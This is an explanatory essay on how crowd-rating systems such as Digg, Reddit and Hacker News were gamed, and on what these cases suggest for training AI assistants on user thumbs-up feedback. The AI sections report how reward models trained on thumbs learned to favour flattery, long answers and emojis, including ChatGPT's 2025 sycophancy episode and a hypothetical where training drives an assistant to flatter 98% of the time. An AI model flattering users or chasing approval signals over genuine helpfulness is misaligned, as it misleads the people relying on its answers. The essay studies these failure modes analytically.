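# Lessons from gamed crowd-rating systems for training AI assistants on user thumbs feedback

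## How votes rank content and how thumbs train a model

A crowd-rating system uses people's judgements to determine what other users see. Reddit and Hacker News, where people share and discuss links, sort their pages largely by votes. Shops such as Amazon show buyers the star ratings that earlier buyers gave. High placement brings money and attention, so people have long tried to get it by means other than pleasing users.

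Companies that build AI assistants now gather similar signals. A user of ChatGPT can press thumbs up or thumbs down under an answer, and other products let users leave a heart or pick the better of two answers. These are all approval signals, meaning any sign that a user liked something. Each is also a proxy, which is something a company measures in place of what it cares about but can't measure, such as whether the answer helped. Training an assistant on these signals changes the model that writes the answers, whereas votes on a site reorder items that already exist.

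### From votes to a front page

Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers, has released its source code, and *Inside the news.yc ranking formula* (2009) sets out the rule it contained:

score = (votes − 1)^0.8 ÷ (age in hours + 2)^1.8 × penalties

Age has a larger exponent than votes, so every story eventually sinks. A two-hour-old story with 31 votes scores about 1.25, and a ten-hour-old story needs about 356 votes to match it. The code left out upvotes from suspected sockpuppets, which are extra accounts created to manipulate voting. It also marked down stories with more comments than votes, on the theory that they were controversial. Having 30 votes and 60 comments cut a story's score by about three quarters. These details kept changing, and by 2013 the comment penalty started at 40 comments, according to *How Hacker News ranking really works* (2013).

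*Deriving the Reddit Formula* (Miller, 2015) analyzes Reddit's 2015 "hot" formula, which adds the base-10 logarithm of a post's net votes (upvotes minus downvotes) to its posting time in seconds divided by 45,000. Ten times the net votes therefore offsets 12.5 hours of age, and going from 1 net vote to 10 lifts a post as much as going from 10 to 100. Miller criticized the formula for ignoring the proportion of upvotes to downvotes. A post with 1,000 upvotes and 900 downvotes gets the same credit as a post with 100 upvotes and no downvotes.

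Rank matters because people read lists from the top. Lerman and Hogg (2014), in *Leveraging Position Bias to Improve Peer Recommendation*, measured how much. They recruited people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, showed them a list of science stories and asked them to vote for the interesting ones. One group saw the stories in a fresh random order each time, which separates the pull of a position from the pull of a story. The top position drew about five times the attention of positions further down. Another group saw the stories in order of votes so far, and there the order had almost frozen after 50 or so people. When the researchers ran that condition a second time with new people, the vote totals of the most appealing quarter of the stories showed no reliable correlation between the two runs. Early votes, partly luck, had decided which good stories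 won. (Ordering by votes did have a merit: it put more of the appealing stories in front of people than the random order did.)

More views then bring more votes. Social Protocols' *Towards a fairer ranking formula for Hacker News* reports on several months of minute-by-minute data from the live site. The story at rank 1 collected 10.2% of all upvotes, compared with 2.4% at rank 10 and 0.4% at rank 40. Some of that gap must reflect better stories, since votes had put them there, but not all of it. Somebody posted the same story three times in two days, and the first two postings got 6 upvotes between them while the third got 437. *Examining Algorithmic Curation on Social Media*, by Chan, Choi and colleagues, studies the causal effect of climbing r/popular, Reddit's feed of trending posts, by matching posts that had just climbed with similar posts that had not. Climbing raised the rate of new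 comments by roughly 8 to 10%. That effect is modest and concerns comments rather than votes, but recent comments in turn helped posts to climb.

A vote total reflects both how much people liked an item and how many people saw it. Social Protocols proposes dividing the total by the number of votes an average story would have collected in the same positions at the same hours.

### From a thumb to a new model

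OpenAI and Anthropic collect the conversation along with the user's thumbs rating. OpenAI may train on the entire conversation around a rating, even if the user has otherwise opted out of training, according to its page *How your data is used to improve model performance*. Anthropic's page for business customers, *Is my data used for model training?*, says that the company stores the whole conversation for up to five years and removes the user's ID before using it. The useful record for training consists of the conversation so far, the response, and the user's label.

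People cannot score every answer a model writes during training, so developers usually build a reward model, a second model that predicts how a person would rate a response. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta did this for the AI characters people chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. One classifier takes a conversation and a reply and estimates the probability of a thumbs up. Others estimate the probability of a thumbs down, a heart, or the user writing back within ten minutes. The main reward model learned from paid annotators.

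Reinforcement learning comes next. As OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains it, the assistant writes responses to a prompt, the company's reward signals score them, and an update makes high-scoring responses more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. Thumbs can be one signal among several, beside correctness and safety, and the weights between them shape the result. Developers also add a penalty for straying from the model they started with, because a model that chases reward alone may stop writing grammatical text. Training then maximises

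average reward − β × (distance from the starting model)

where β sets the strength of the penalty. In theory the best solution multiplies the starting probability of each response by e^(reward/β) and rescales, so with a small β even a slight advantage in reward counts for a lot.

A developer can also skip the reward model. *KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024) proposes a method that trains directly on responses labelled "desirable" or "undesirable". It makes the desirable ones more probable and the undesirable ones less probable, relative to the starting model, and the adjustments get smaller once a response's probability has moved a long way. On models of 1 to 30 billion parameters, it matched or beat a standard method that needs pairs of answers. The single examples in that comparison mostly came from splitting existing pairs, so the result shows that training can work without pairs,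 but not that thumbs from the public are as good as curated labels.

Then the company releases the new model, users rate its answers, and the cycle starts again. Nie and colleagues went through 15 versions this way. A model trained on conversations with the latest version produced 10.6% deeper engagement than one trained on conversations with older versions. This gives companies a good commercial reason to repeat the cycle quickly, and each round changes the answers that users rate in the next.

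### One answer at a time

Paid raters usually see two answers to the same prompt and choose the one they prefer. The Bradley-Terry model, the standard way to learn from these choices, gives each answer a score r and sets the probability that a rater prefers A to B at 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))). Because this probability depends only on the difference between the scores, anything that affects both equally, such as the topic, the difficulty of the question or the rater's mood, cancels out.

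A thumb rates one answer, with no second answer to compare it with. Generating a second would take more computation and give the user more to read. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) note in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* that companies generally get free feedback only in this unpaired form. *ToolRec* (2026), which describes a system that suggests queries to users of a phone assistant, calls paired data "highly impractical" to obtain in live use. OpenAI does show some ChatGPT users two answers side by side, but most ratings are for single answers.

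This makes thumbs easy to misread. Nie and colleagues found that the ratio of positive to negative labels differed a lot between kinds of conversation, such as romantic role-play and image requests, so a classifier could score well by recognising the kind of conversation rather than the quality of the reply. Users often gave no thumbs up to an early clarifying question but rewarded the concrete answer that followed, which trained the classifier to favour long answers over clarifying questions. They also tended to press thumbs up at the end of a chat, alongside thanks and good-nights, and the classifier learned to favour flattery. The team ended up using its thumbs-up classifier only to help select training examples, not for reinforcement learning.

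Still, users have information that a model lacks. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, planted errors in good answers and asked models to improve them. A small model fixed 43% of the errors unaided and 78% with a simulated user's comment; a larger one fixed 86% unaided and 96% with a comment. But these were written comments, some of which explained the fix, and a thumbs-up or thumbs-down alone carries far less information.

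### Three readers in a hundred against five

In a hypothetical case, people ask an assistant what it thinks of their business plan. It can give a candid answer that names the plan's flaw or a flattering one that praises the plan. A thousand people read each answer.

| | Candid answer | Flattering answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Thumbs up | 30 (3%) | 50 (5%) |
| Thumbs down | 10 (1%) | 10 (1%) |
| No rating | 960 (96%) | 940 (94%) |
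| Approval among raters | 75% | 83% |

About 95% of the readers left no rating. The 5% who did are a high share compared with Meta's assistant, where only about one message in a thousand gets a heart.

Three ways of training on thumbs all favour the flattering answer. A reward model that learns only from the rated answers will score the candid answer at 0.75 and the flattering one at 0.83. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used a different scheme for hearts, with 1 for a reaction and 0 for none. Applied to thumbs up, that scheme gives 0.03 and 0.05, and it counts each silent reader as a failure. Training directly on the labels uses 50 examples in favour of flattery and 30 in favour of candour, with 10 against each.

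Training can then widen the gap. Suppose the assistant starts out giving the two answers equally often, and the reward is approval among raters. By the formula for the best solution, it will flatter 70% of the time if β is 0.1, and over 98% of the time if β is 0.02. In the second case, a difference of two thumbs per hundred readers determines which answer nearly everyone reads.

The silent readers may or may not agree with the raters. Suppose a survey a month later found that the candid answer had helped 600 of its thousand readers and the flattering one had helped 200. The log of thumbs would be the same. Even a million thumbs would only make the 75% and 83% figures more precise.

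### Four kinds of failure

Nobody cheated in that example, so a company that searched for fake accounts would find none. It helps to distinguish four kinds of failure because they need different remedies.

Manipulated votes come from people who want to change a result, not report an opinion. A seller may vote through a hundred accounts, or friends may agree to vote for one another's posts. Similarly, Williams and colleagues mention users who deliberately reward an assistant's harmful answers to teach the model to give them.

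Voter drift is a change over time in who votes or in what voters reward. If a forum for programmers fills up with people who came for the politics, its front page will change even though its ranking formula stays the same.

Content drift occurs when what people or models produce, or what a site shows, shifts toward what earns votes. Chan and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Gurjar and colleagues of social media users who had gone viral. Afterwards, these users posted more often, and their posts became more like the one that had gone viral.

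Changes in conversations and changes in how annotators judge them can look alike. One of Meta's reward models, trained on data up to September 2024, agreed with annotators on 72.5% of that month's comparisons but only 57.5% of December's. Guessing would get 50%. Nie and colleagues had kept the annotators' guidelines nearly constant, so the conversations had probably changed more than the annotators' judgments, but the figures can't prove it.

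The remaining failure is that a thumb can accurately record that a user liked an answer without measuring whether the answer was good. Users can like a bad answer because they enjoy agreement, rate it before its consequences arrive, and can't see everything the assistant did, such as whether a booking went through. OpenAI thinks thumbs data probably helped make ChatGPT more flattering after an April 2025 update.

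Much of this gets worse once something depends on the votes. Goodhart's law says that when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure. Meta's twelfth version is an example. The reward model for user traffic scored its replies higher than the previous version's 70.7% of the time, well above the usual 50 to 65%. The company then ran an A/B test, a live trial in which randomly chosen users get different versions, and found that the breadth of engagement rose by only 0.05% while its depth fell by 2.9%. Among other changes, the new version had started using a great many emojis. Nie and colleagues now treat a score above 65% as a warning. Engagement is also a proxy, and the test could not show whether the characters were good for the people talking to them.

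### Many producers or one

Each of the millions of people who post on Reddit decides whether to chase votes. Some do, but others keep writing long, careful posts that get few upvotes, and a patient reader can still find them. Moderators can ban a spammer and leave everyone else alone.

An assistant is a single producer, and it adapts through training rather than by choice. Training strengthens whatever earned reward, whether or not anybody at the company wanted it, and the next release brings the result to every user. Users cannot scroll down to another author who chose not to flatter them. But the company can control its assistant in ways that a voting site like Reddit cannot control its posters. It can change the weight of the thumbs, test the new model before release, or bring back the old one. The loop between votes and rank also has no direct counterpart, since a user normally sees neither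 other people's thumbs nor a list sorted by them.

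## Digg: voting blocs, burying campaigns and bots

On Digg, a link-sharing site that Kevin Rose started in 2004, anyone could see who had voted for a story, and users could follow their friends' votes as they came in. Votes quickly attracted more votes, and groups of users learned to start this process themselves. In response, Digg changed its ranking rule and its pages, later imposed mass bans, and in 2026 stopped relying on the public's votes.

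### What a place on the front page was worth

Users could vote for a story ("digg" it) or against it ("bury" it). New links went into a queue of upcoming stories, and Digg's software promoted a few of them to the front page. Lerman and Galstyan (2008), in *Analysis of Social Voting Patterns on Digg*, describe the queue as it was in June 2006. One or two links arrived every minute and each page held 15, so a new link dropped off the first page within about 15 minutes. Digg kept its promotion rule secret, but in their data every front-page story had at least 43 votes and every story in the queue had 42 or fewer.

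Zhu (2009), in *Measurement and Analysis of an Online Content Voting Network*, counted 257,536 submissions to Digg in a month of spring 2009, of which 4,571, or fewer than 2%, reached the front page. Zhu also found that stories received 456% more votes after promotion than in an equal period before it. Stories left in the queue got 95% fewer votes in their second three days than in their first three. Because front-page content could draw several million views a day, advertisers paid for votes through a service called Subvert and Profit, which bought them from users.

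### Thirty users and their friends

In April 2006 a blogger posted screenshots of the voter lists for two Digg stories. The same 16 people, including Rose, had voted for both in the same order. That September another blogger pointed out how many recent front-page stories had votes from the Top 30, the users whose submissions reached the front page most often according to Digg's public ranking. *Digg's Design Dilemma* (2006), a post on the web-design blog Bokardo, took the two episodes as strong evidence that a small group was inflating stories. It blamed the site's design, arguing that the users were only doing what the site made easy.

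The friends list was the main culprit. A user who named somebody as a friend became that person's "fan" and got a page showing what friends had recently submitted or dugg, with the newest votes first and a button to add one's own. Anyone who refreshed the page all day could vote for every friend's story within minutes. Thirty people doing this for one another could supply 30 of the 43 votes a story needed, and they didn't need a secret agreement to do it. (Sixteen people voting in the same order twice is harder to put down to habit.)

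Lerman and Galstyan measured how much of the early voting came through these links. They took about 200 stories that had recently reached the front page of Digg's technology section, with each story's voters in order, and counted a vote as in-network if the voter was a fan of someone who had already voted for the story. In 30% of the stories, at least half of the first ten votes were in-network. The more of the first 6, 10 or 20 votes were in-network, the lower the story's final total tended to be. Many stories from the best-connected users never reached 520 votes, the researchers' threshold for an interesting story, while almost all the front-page stories from poorly connected users passed it. One of the exceptions was a little-known user's story that stalled at 185 votes, which had received an early vote from Rose, the user with the most fans.

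One would expect this pattern from a fixed threshold. If a submitter's circle supplies 20 of the 43 votes needed, only 23 other people have to like the story, whereas an unknown submitter has to win over nearly all 43. The front page then showed both stories to a much larger audience, whose votes revealed the difference in how widely they appealed. The sample contains only stories that reached the front page, so it can't show how many good stories by unknown users didn't.

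A small group of users also had outsized influence in other ways. By June 2006, the thousand highest-ranked users had submitted more than 15,000 front-page stories, and about thirty of them (the top 3%) had submitted 35% of those stories. Three years later, Zhu examined votes instead and found that each of the 100 most effective voters had voted for 14.4% to 34.6% of the stories that reached the front page in the month studied (roughly 660 to 1,580 stories) before they were promoted. Between 24% and 45% of the stories each voter backed in the queue were promoted. Some of that must reflect good taste or a habit of voting for stories that were already rising, so the figures are an upper limit on these voters' influence.

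Most users took little notice of their friends when voting. Zhu scored each user from 0 to 1 for how closely their votes matched their friends' votes, and 97% scored below 0.4. Hogg and Lerman (2012), in *Social Dynamics of Digg*, analyzed more than 3 million votes on the 3,553 stories promoted in June 2009 and found that people with no link to earlier voters cast the largest share. The number of votes from a submitter's own fans had almost no correlation (0.05) with the number from these unconnected voters. A bloc therefore mattered mainly in the first few dozen votes, which decided whether everyone else would see the story, and had little power over the final total.

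### Counting some votes for less

Within days of the September 2006 accusations, Digg announced that its promotion rule would consider the "unique digging diversity" of a story's voters. Votes from users who followed "a gaming pattern" would count for less, and a story they backed would need a more varied group of voters to be promoted.

Digg never published the formula, but a made-up one shows the idea. Suppose a story needs 40 points. A vote normally counts as 1 point, but it counts as only a quarter of a point if the voter often votes with someone who has already voted for the story. Thirty friends who always vote together then contribute 8.25 points, 1 from the first and 7.25 from the other 29. Their story now needs votes from 32 strangers instead of 10.

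The rule also discounts the votes of thirty astronomers who have never met but like the same stories, because their voting records look just like the bloc's. This makes it harder for a specialist subject to reach the front page. Thirty newly created accounts have no shared history, so each of their votes counts in full. A rule of this kind therefore works best against people who use their real accounts and have voted together for a while.

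A company that trains an assistant on thumbs feedback would find the rule hard to copy. Digg could compare users who had voted on the same stories, but most of an assistant's answers have only one reader.

Lerman and Galstyan report that the change altered the mix of stories on the front page, but they couldn't tell whether it affected how votes spread among friends. Zhu suspected in 2009 that Digg was still counting every vote equally, but some of Zhu's data is consistent with unequal counting. Of the stories that never left the queue, 7.9% had at least as many votes as some that did, and one had 1,936. When Zhu weighted each vote by how well connected the voter was, the totals for these stories fell into the normal range, so many of their votes had come from poorly connected users. A rule that discounted some votes could have held these stories back, but so could buries or a decision by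 staff. Zhu gave the last explanation for one heavily backed story that had still not been promoted after nearly two months.

Bokardo argued that the whole approach was mistaken, because users would find a way around each new rule and Digg would have to keep changing it. It favored hiding the rankings and most of the voting so that people would make up their own minds.

### Removing the list and slowing the button

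Digg went some way in that direction. In February 2007 it took down its public list of top users. Willison (2007) noted the change on his blog that day, in *2nd February 2007*. (An account on Bokardo dates these events to 2006, which must be a slip, since the Top 30 were still on display in September 2006.) Rose explained that some outlets were accusing people who had spent hundreds or thousands of hours on Digg of manipulating it. He also thought the list had outlived its purpose of encouraging submissions, since Digg was by then getting more than 5,000 a day.

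Chris Finke, a developer, soon rebuilt the list from Digg's public pages. He predicted that paid voting would continue and that only the hardworking users who no longer got credit would lose out. Bokardo's *Digg's Design Dilemma Redux* (2007) replies that a list on somebody else's site attracts too little attention to matter much as a prize. That is plausible, but Finke's main point still holds, because a person who sells votes does not need a public ranking to get paid.

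In September 2007 Digg changed the friends page as well. Users could still see what their friends had submitted, but they had to open each story's page to vote for it. Bokardo guessed that voting for all of one's friends' stories would take about ten times as long as before.

Zhu's figures suggest that the redesign didn't slow people down much. Between December 2004 and March 2009, nearly 13% of all votes came within five seconds of the same user's previous vote, and about 35% came within a minute, which is rarely long enough to find and read an article. The pattern was much the same in the following month, a year and a half after the redesign. Fast voting doesn't prove cheating, since a person can read ten articles and then vote for them all in a row. But if the new page had seriously hindered people who voted without reading, we would expect fewer rapid votes by 2009.

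Both changes were easy to make and did no harm to ordinary readers. But removing the list took away recognition from the most active contributors, and Digg depended on them for much of its front page.

### The revolt of 2008

Early in 2008 Digg changed its promotion rule again without announcing it first, and users worked out the change from the vote counts. According to Search Engine Land's *Digg Updates Algorithm*, one story needed 156 diggs and seven and a half hours to reach the front page, when fewer than 100 diggs would have been enough a week earlier.

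The three users with the most successful submissions held an emergency session of their unofficial podcast about Digg. The top users were ready to propose a boycott of the site until the following Monday. Rose and Digg's chief executive, Jay Adelson, phoned in at 11 p.m. Pacific time. They said that the rule was meant to make sure a diverse crowd voted for each story, that it was still settling down, and that Digg was also building a system to recommend stories based on a person's past votes. Callers asked about a rumoured list of websites whose stories Digg buried automatically, and neither man explicitly denied its existence. Search Engine Land's contributor wrote up the call and submitted the article to Digg, where it was buried within an hour.

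The two sides couldn't agree because the heaviest contributors, whose friends reliably voted for them, lost most from the change and believed they had earned their audience. Digg also kept the rule secret to make it harder to game, so it couldn't prove to them that it was applying the rule fairly, and every story that failed looked like possible censorship.

The higher vote counts didn't last. In Zhu's data from spring 2009, some stories reached the front page with as few as 15 votes. Digg may still have been looking for varied voters, since 15 unconnected people may be better evidence than 150 friends. An outsider therefore can't judge how strict the rule was from the number of votes required.

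### The Digg Patriots

In May 2009 a group of politically conservative users set up a private mailing list, called themselves the Digg Patriots, and began coordinating their votes. In August 2010 a progressive activist writing as OleOleOlson exposed them, and the list's emails leaked. *Bury Until They Change Their Ways*, Peterson's case study based on his graduate work at MIT, draws on nearly 13,000 of these emails, covering 11 months.

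When a member spotted a new link that seemed liberal, they sent it to the list with a short summary and a call to bury it. Members also asked for diggs for conservative stories, especially one another's. Almost 7,000 links appear in the emails. Peterson thinks that number greatly understates the group's activity, because one member alone dugg 76,000 links between April 2009 and August 2010, or roughly 150 a day.

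The group had also worked out that Digg's ranking rule treated comments as a sign of interest. Members therefore told one another not to comment on stories they wanted to rank lower, however annoying the stories were. On conservative stories, they provoked liberals into replying, which pushed those stories up.

Members cultivated "mutuals", outsiders who agreed to follow them and be followed back, to get more votes than the group could cast alone. They tracked how quickly and regularly each mutual voted for their submissions and dropped the slow ones, regardless of their politics. "I look at their stats," one member wrote. Another advised colleagues to build 90 to 100 such friendships and to vote early for every story those friends submitted.

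These mutuals were an effective way around a rule that rewarded varied voters. Someone who votes for a Patriot's story as part of a trade, but otherwise votes for stories about football and gadgets, looks like the independent supporter Digg wanted. The member with 76,000 diggs submitted over 1,600 articles in that time, and 20% of them reached the front page, compared with under 2% for Digg as a whole in spring 2009. An experienced submitter would beat the average without help, but the gap is large, and it opened up years after Digg had started to discount bloc votes.

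A bloc that wants to promote a story has to find enough votes to pass the threshold, and the front-page audience can still ignore the story afterwards. Burying a story early only requires keeping it in the queue, where it will lose nearly all its readers within three days, so nobody else gets the chance to disagree. Digg's 2006 announcement addressed the people digging stories but not those burying them. Digg also published much less data about buries than about diggs, which left people whose stories were buried with little evidence of what had happened.

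The emails prove that the group existed, what its members asked one another to do and how they did it. They can't show how many of the 7,000 links would have reached the front page without the group, since about 98% of all links never got there. OleOleOlson's headline claimed "massive censorship", but there is much less evidence of the group's effects than of its intent.

The members' defence was that liberals outnumbered them on Digg, and that an unorganised minority always loses in a system that simply adds up votes. Peterson calls them censors but grants that one could also see them as a determined minority getting out the vote. That is a fair description of the digging, but it fits the burying less well, because hiding other people's stories does nothing to make one's own case heard. They did have a point about vote totals, and it is one reason for the interest in bridging-based ranking,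 which favours items approved by people who usually disagree.

### The redesign of 2010

Digg launched a complete redesign in the same month as the leak. The blog post *Digg is gone again* recalls with some bitterness that the redesign took away the bury button. A redesign of that size must have been under way long before the emails came out, so it was probably not a response to them. Removing the button would still have ended burying campaigns, but it would also have prevented honest votes against bad stories.

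Users hated the new site for many reasons, and some protested by coordinating their votes to fill the front page with links to Reddit, Digg's main rival. The technology writer Ingram thinks this helped Reddit gain momentum. Many of Digg's users moved there for good, and in 2012 the owners broke Digg up and sold it. Vote manipulation had damaged Digg's reputation for years, but users left because of a change the company imposed.

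### Bots in 2026

Rose and Alexis Ohanian, a co-founder of Reddit, bought Digg back in March 2025. They opened it to the public in January 2026 after a closed trial, and they expected trouble from AI-generated spam, as 9to5Mac's *Digg and Reddit creators relaunch Digg to compete with Reddit* reported. They planned to combine many weak signs that a user was a real person. A forum for owners of a smart ring might ask for proof that members had bought one, and the phone app might detect that several users had attended the same meetup. Rose didn't expect any "one silver bullet", according to Slashdot's *Digg Launches Its New Reddit Rival To the Public* (2026).

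Digg closed again on March 13, two months later. In *A Hard Reset, and What Comes Next* (2026), its chief executive, Justin Mezzell, wrote that spammers had noticed that Google still gave weight to links from Digg and had arrived within hours of the launch. Digg banned tens of thousands of accounts and used its own tools and outside vendors, but none of it was enough. Mezzell concluded that a site has lost its foundation "when you can't trust that the votes, the comments, and the engagement" are real.

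The attackers wanted a link that Google would count, and they could get one whether or not anybody was reading Digg. A new site usually has a quiet period before it becomes worth attacking, but Digg had its old reputation with search engines from the first day and none of its old community to outvote the bots.

Bots may not have been the main reason for the closure. In his statement, Mezzell also blames the difficulty of getting people to leave their existing communities, and admits that Digg had not found a product enough people wanted. He doesn't estimate what share of the votes was fake. Some readers of Slashdot, a much older technology forum, were unconvinced, and one commenter on its *Digg Relaunch Fails* (2026) called AI spam "painfully obvious most of the time". But bad writing can only give a bot away when it comments, because a vote contains no text.

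Zhu had already found signs of fake accounts on Digg in 2009. Some stories had many votes from accounts created the day the story was submitted, and some groups of usernames differed only in their final digits. Zhu didn't treat this as proof of a Sybil attack, in which one party acts through many accounts, but did propose a defence based on PageRank, Google's method of ranking web pages by who links to them. Users get a high score if other high-scoring users are their fans, and a story's total is the sum of its voters' scores, so a thousand new accounts with no fans would add almost nothing.

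Zhu tested this defence only on past data, when nobody was trying to beat it. It would also have given even more power to the people whose dominance caused the scandal of 2006, because 76 of the 100 most effective voters in 2009 were already in the top 0.1% of users by PageRank. Diversity weighting has the opposite weakness, because it restrains established groups but counts newcomers' votes in full, and Digg needed protection from both.

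Several of the Slashdot commenters recommended charging a small fee for each account, as the forum Something Awful has long done. At $10 an account, a hundred fake votes would cost $1,000 the first time, and the buyer would lose that money if moderators banned the accounts. The fee would stop somebody who wants one cheap link, but not an advertiser who expects to earn more than $1,000 from the front page, and it would keep out plenty of honest people. Digg's earliest members had paid $5 each to join the closed trial. After the closure, some of them complained that they had heard nothing from the company, and a user writing for the blog Set Side B described how everyone's posts, comments and votes disappeared without warning.

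### A thousand chosen people

In May 2026 Digg came back as a site for news about AI, with Rose as chief executive. It now looks for stories in the posts of 1,000 people who work in AI research, investing and media. Engadget's *Digg is back again, this time to aggregate AI news* reports that Digg built the list from the record of who follows whom on X, and that Sam Altman of OpenAI is at the top.

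This deals with bots more thoroughly than anything Digg had tried before, because new accounts no longer affect what the site shows. It also takes away ordinary users' influence. In 2006 people were outraged that thirty users had so much influence over a front page meant to belong to everybody, and Digg now deliberately gives that influence to a thousand people. The site is also exposed to any weakness in the list. Followers on X can be fake, and a company that wants attention can try to win over one of the thousand. A writer at 9to5Mac expected this version to last even less time than the one before.

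## Reddit and Hacker News: early votes and content that is quick to judge

Most people who vote on Reddit or Hacker News vote based on whether they like a post, not as part of a bloc. Their votes can still produce a misleading ranking, because people tend to follow earlier votes and often judge a link by its headline.

### What one false vote does

*Social influence bias* (Muchnik, Aral and Taylor, 2013) tested whether seeing a score changes how people vote. The experiment ran for five months on an unnamed news site similar to Reddit, where the researchers gave some new comments a single false vote as soon as users posted them. It covered 101,281 comments, according to MIT News' *How online ratings affect your judgment*. Smithsonian Magazine's *Science Shows How Reddit Users Are Like Sheep* reports that 4,049 got a false upvote and 95,290 got no false vote, which leaves 1,942 with a false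 downvote.

The next person to see a falsely upvoted comment was 32% more likely than usual to upvote it. The effect accumulated over later votes, and these comments' final scores were 25% higher on average. Good comments also attract early votes, so only random assignment could separate the influence of the vote from the quality of the comment.

The site listed comments by time, so an extra vote couldn't move a comment up the page, and people must have been responding to the number itself. The number might have attracted friendlier voters or changed the usual voters' opinions. Taylor (2013), in *Science paper on Social Influence Bias*, explains that the team could tell these effects apart because they observed the same users many times. They found little sign that the mix of voters changed, and some evidence that people changed their opinions.

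A false downvote had no lasting effect, because some people added downvotes but others upvoted the comment to correct the score, and the two cancelled out. Duncan Watts of Microsoft Research, who had run earlier experiments on social influence, told MIT News that this would be easier to explain if people on the site were generally inclined to be positive. Herding appeared in politics, business, and culture and society, but not in economics, IT, general news or the "fun" category. The 25% figure is an average for one site, and other sites may differ considerably.

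In *Rating Effects on Social News Posts and Comments*, Glenski and Weninger (2016) ran a similar experiment on Reddit, where votes also affect an item's position. Every two minutes from September 2013 to January 2014, their program picked the newest post and randomly gave it an upvote, a downvote or nothing, after a delay of up to an hour. Four days later they recorded the final score and subtracted their own vote. They did this for 93,019 posts and, separately, for a large sample of comments.

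| | One false upvote | One false downvote |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Comments on the unnamed news site | 25% higher final score | No lasting change |
| Posts on Reddit | 11% higher | 5% lower |
| Comments on Reddit | No clear change in the average | 37% lower |

Most Reddit posts ended with a score of 2 or less, so the extra vote made no difference to a typical post. It mattered most for the few that became popular. A falsely upvoted post was 7.9% more likely than an untouched one to reach a score of 1,000, and 24.6% more likely to reach 2,000.

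Reddit's formula helps explain how one vote can matter that much. The 2015 version uses the logarithm of a post's net votes, so going from one net vote to two raises the post as much as being about 3.8 hours newer would, while going from 1,000 to 1,001 is equivalent to only about 20 seconds. The second net upvote therefore has several hundred times the influence of the thousandth.

The results for Reddit comments deserve less trust. Three equally likely treatments should have produced groups within a few hundred of 32,000 comments each, but the actual groups had 35,704, 31,830 and 28,952. Glenski and Weninger also give the total as 128,316 in one place and 96,486 in another. Comments probably dropped out of the groups at different rates, which could have distorted the 37% figure. Even without uneven dropout, the effect could have been large, because Reddit showed only the top 200 comments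 by default, so one downvote in a busy thread could hide a comment from most readers.

Voters don't seem to notice any of this. Glenski and Weninger cite a survey in which Reddit users said other people's opinions had little effect on their votes.

### Voting without opening the link

In *Consumers and Curators*, Glenski, Pennycuff and Weninger (2017) studied what Reddit users do before they vote. They recruited 309 users to install a browser extension that logged their clicks, page loads and votes for a year from August 2015. Participants voted on 41,540 posts, and in 73% of cases they had opened neither the content nor the comments before voting. Of the voters, 31% opened one or the other first less than a fifth of the time, and only 17% did so at least four-fifths of the time. Frequent voters were no more likely than infrequent ones to vote without looking.

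Some of the 73% of votes cast without opening the link may still have been well informed, because some posts consist of a joke that fits in the title, and a participant might already have read an article somewhere else. Some of the other 27% may have been poorly informed, since people can open a link without reading it. The participants were volunteers who knew that the extension was recording them, which if anything should have made them more careful.

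The logs also show that about half the participants voted in less than 1% of their interactions with the site.

No comparable logs exist for Hacker News, but Luu (2013), in *Randomize HN*, thought most people there also voted and commented based on the title. Luu suggested an easy way to check this, by finding an article with a misleading title and reading the comments people left before somebody pointed out the mistake.

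### Why quick content wins

Paul Graham, who started Hacker News in 2007, had already described the effect of such habits in *What I've Learned from Hacker News* (2009). His "Fluff Principle" holds that on a site where users vote on news, "the links that are easiest to judge will take over" unless somebody prevents it. It takes work to decide whether a proof of a new theorem deserves an upvote. An amusing cartoon takes less, and a rant with a rallying cry for a title takes none, because people who agree with the title upvote it without reading it.

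The principle holds even if everyone votes carefully. Suppose 100 people open a cartoon and 100 others open a long essay. Sixty upvote the cartoon within a minute. Only 15 finish the essay that evening, and 12 of them upvote it. So 80% of the people who finished the essay upvoted it, compared with 60% for the cartoon, but the cartoon has five times as many votes. Under Reddit's 2015 formula, that lead raises the cartoon's ranking score as much as being posted almost nine hours later would.

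Answers from an AI assistant also differ in how quickly people can judge them. Anyone can see at a glance that an answer is friendly and neatly laid out, but checking its tax calculation might take an hour.

The browsing logs support the premise that users cast many votes without reading. They don't show that light content pushes out better content, and the record of Hacker News is mixed on whether it does. By February 2009 the site had grown from about 1,600 visitors each weekday to about 22,000. Graham thought the front page still had roughly the same stories it would have had at the start. He had expected to need to weight votes to keep junk off it, but so far he hadn't. He wasn't sure why. Perhaps only the more thoughtful users bothered to submit and upvote links, or perhaps newcomers learned what to submit from the front page.

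However, Graham and his editors also removed fluff by hand. They banned kitten pictures and political diatribes as off-topic, deleted empty rants even when they were about programming, and blocked some sites. They also rewrote sensational titles, which makes sense if many people vote on the title alone. A setting let users see what the editors had removed, which Graham thought kept the editors honest. Because of this editing, nobody can tell from the front page whether the principle is weak or the editors were good at their job.

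Comments got less of this attention, and Graham thought their typical quality might have slipped. He worried most about dumb jokes, which are quick to write and attract more dumb jokes in reply.

Graham also noticed that writers had begun to produce articles specifically to draw traffic from voting sites, and that some people posted the same argument twice, as a flame on Reddit and in a more subdued version on Hacker News. These are one person's observations, not counts, but they suggest that writers adapt to the voters they expect.

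### When more people vote

Graham tried to influence who those voters were. He kept the design of Hacker News as plain as possible, so that only the ideas would interest a newcomer. He believed Reddit, which removed nothing but spam and wanted to grow fast, had turned into a free-for-all.

This claim about voter drift is hard to check. A good test would compare how longstanding users and newcomers voted over several years, but Reddit's public data doesn't even include the time of each vote. The evidence that growth lowered voters' standards is therefore mostly recollection, and Graham was not a neutral witness, since he ran a competing site. His account of the Hacker News front page also suggests that a site can grow 14-fold in two years without much damage.

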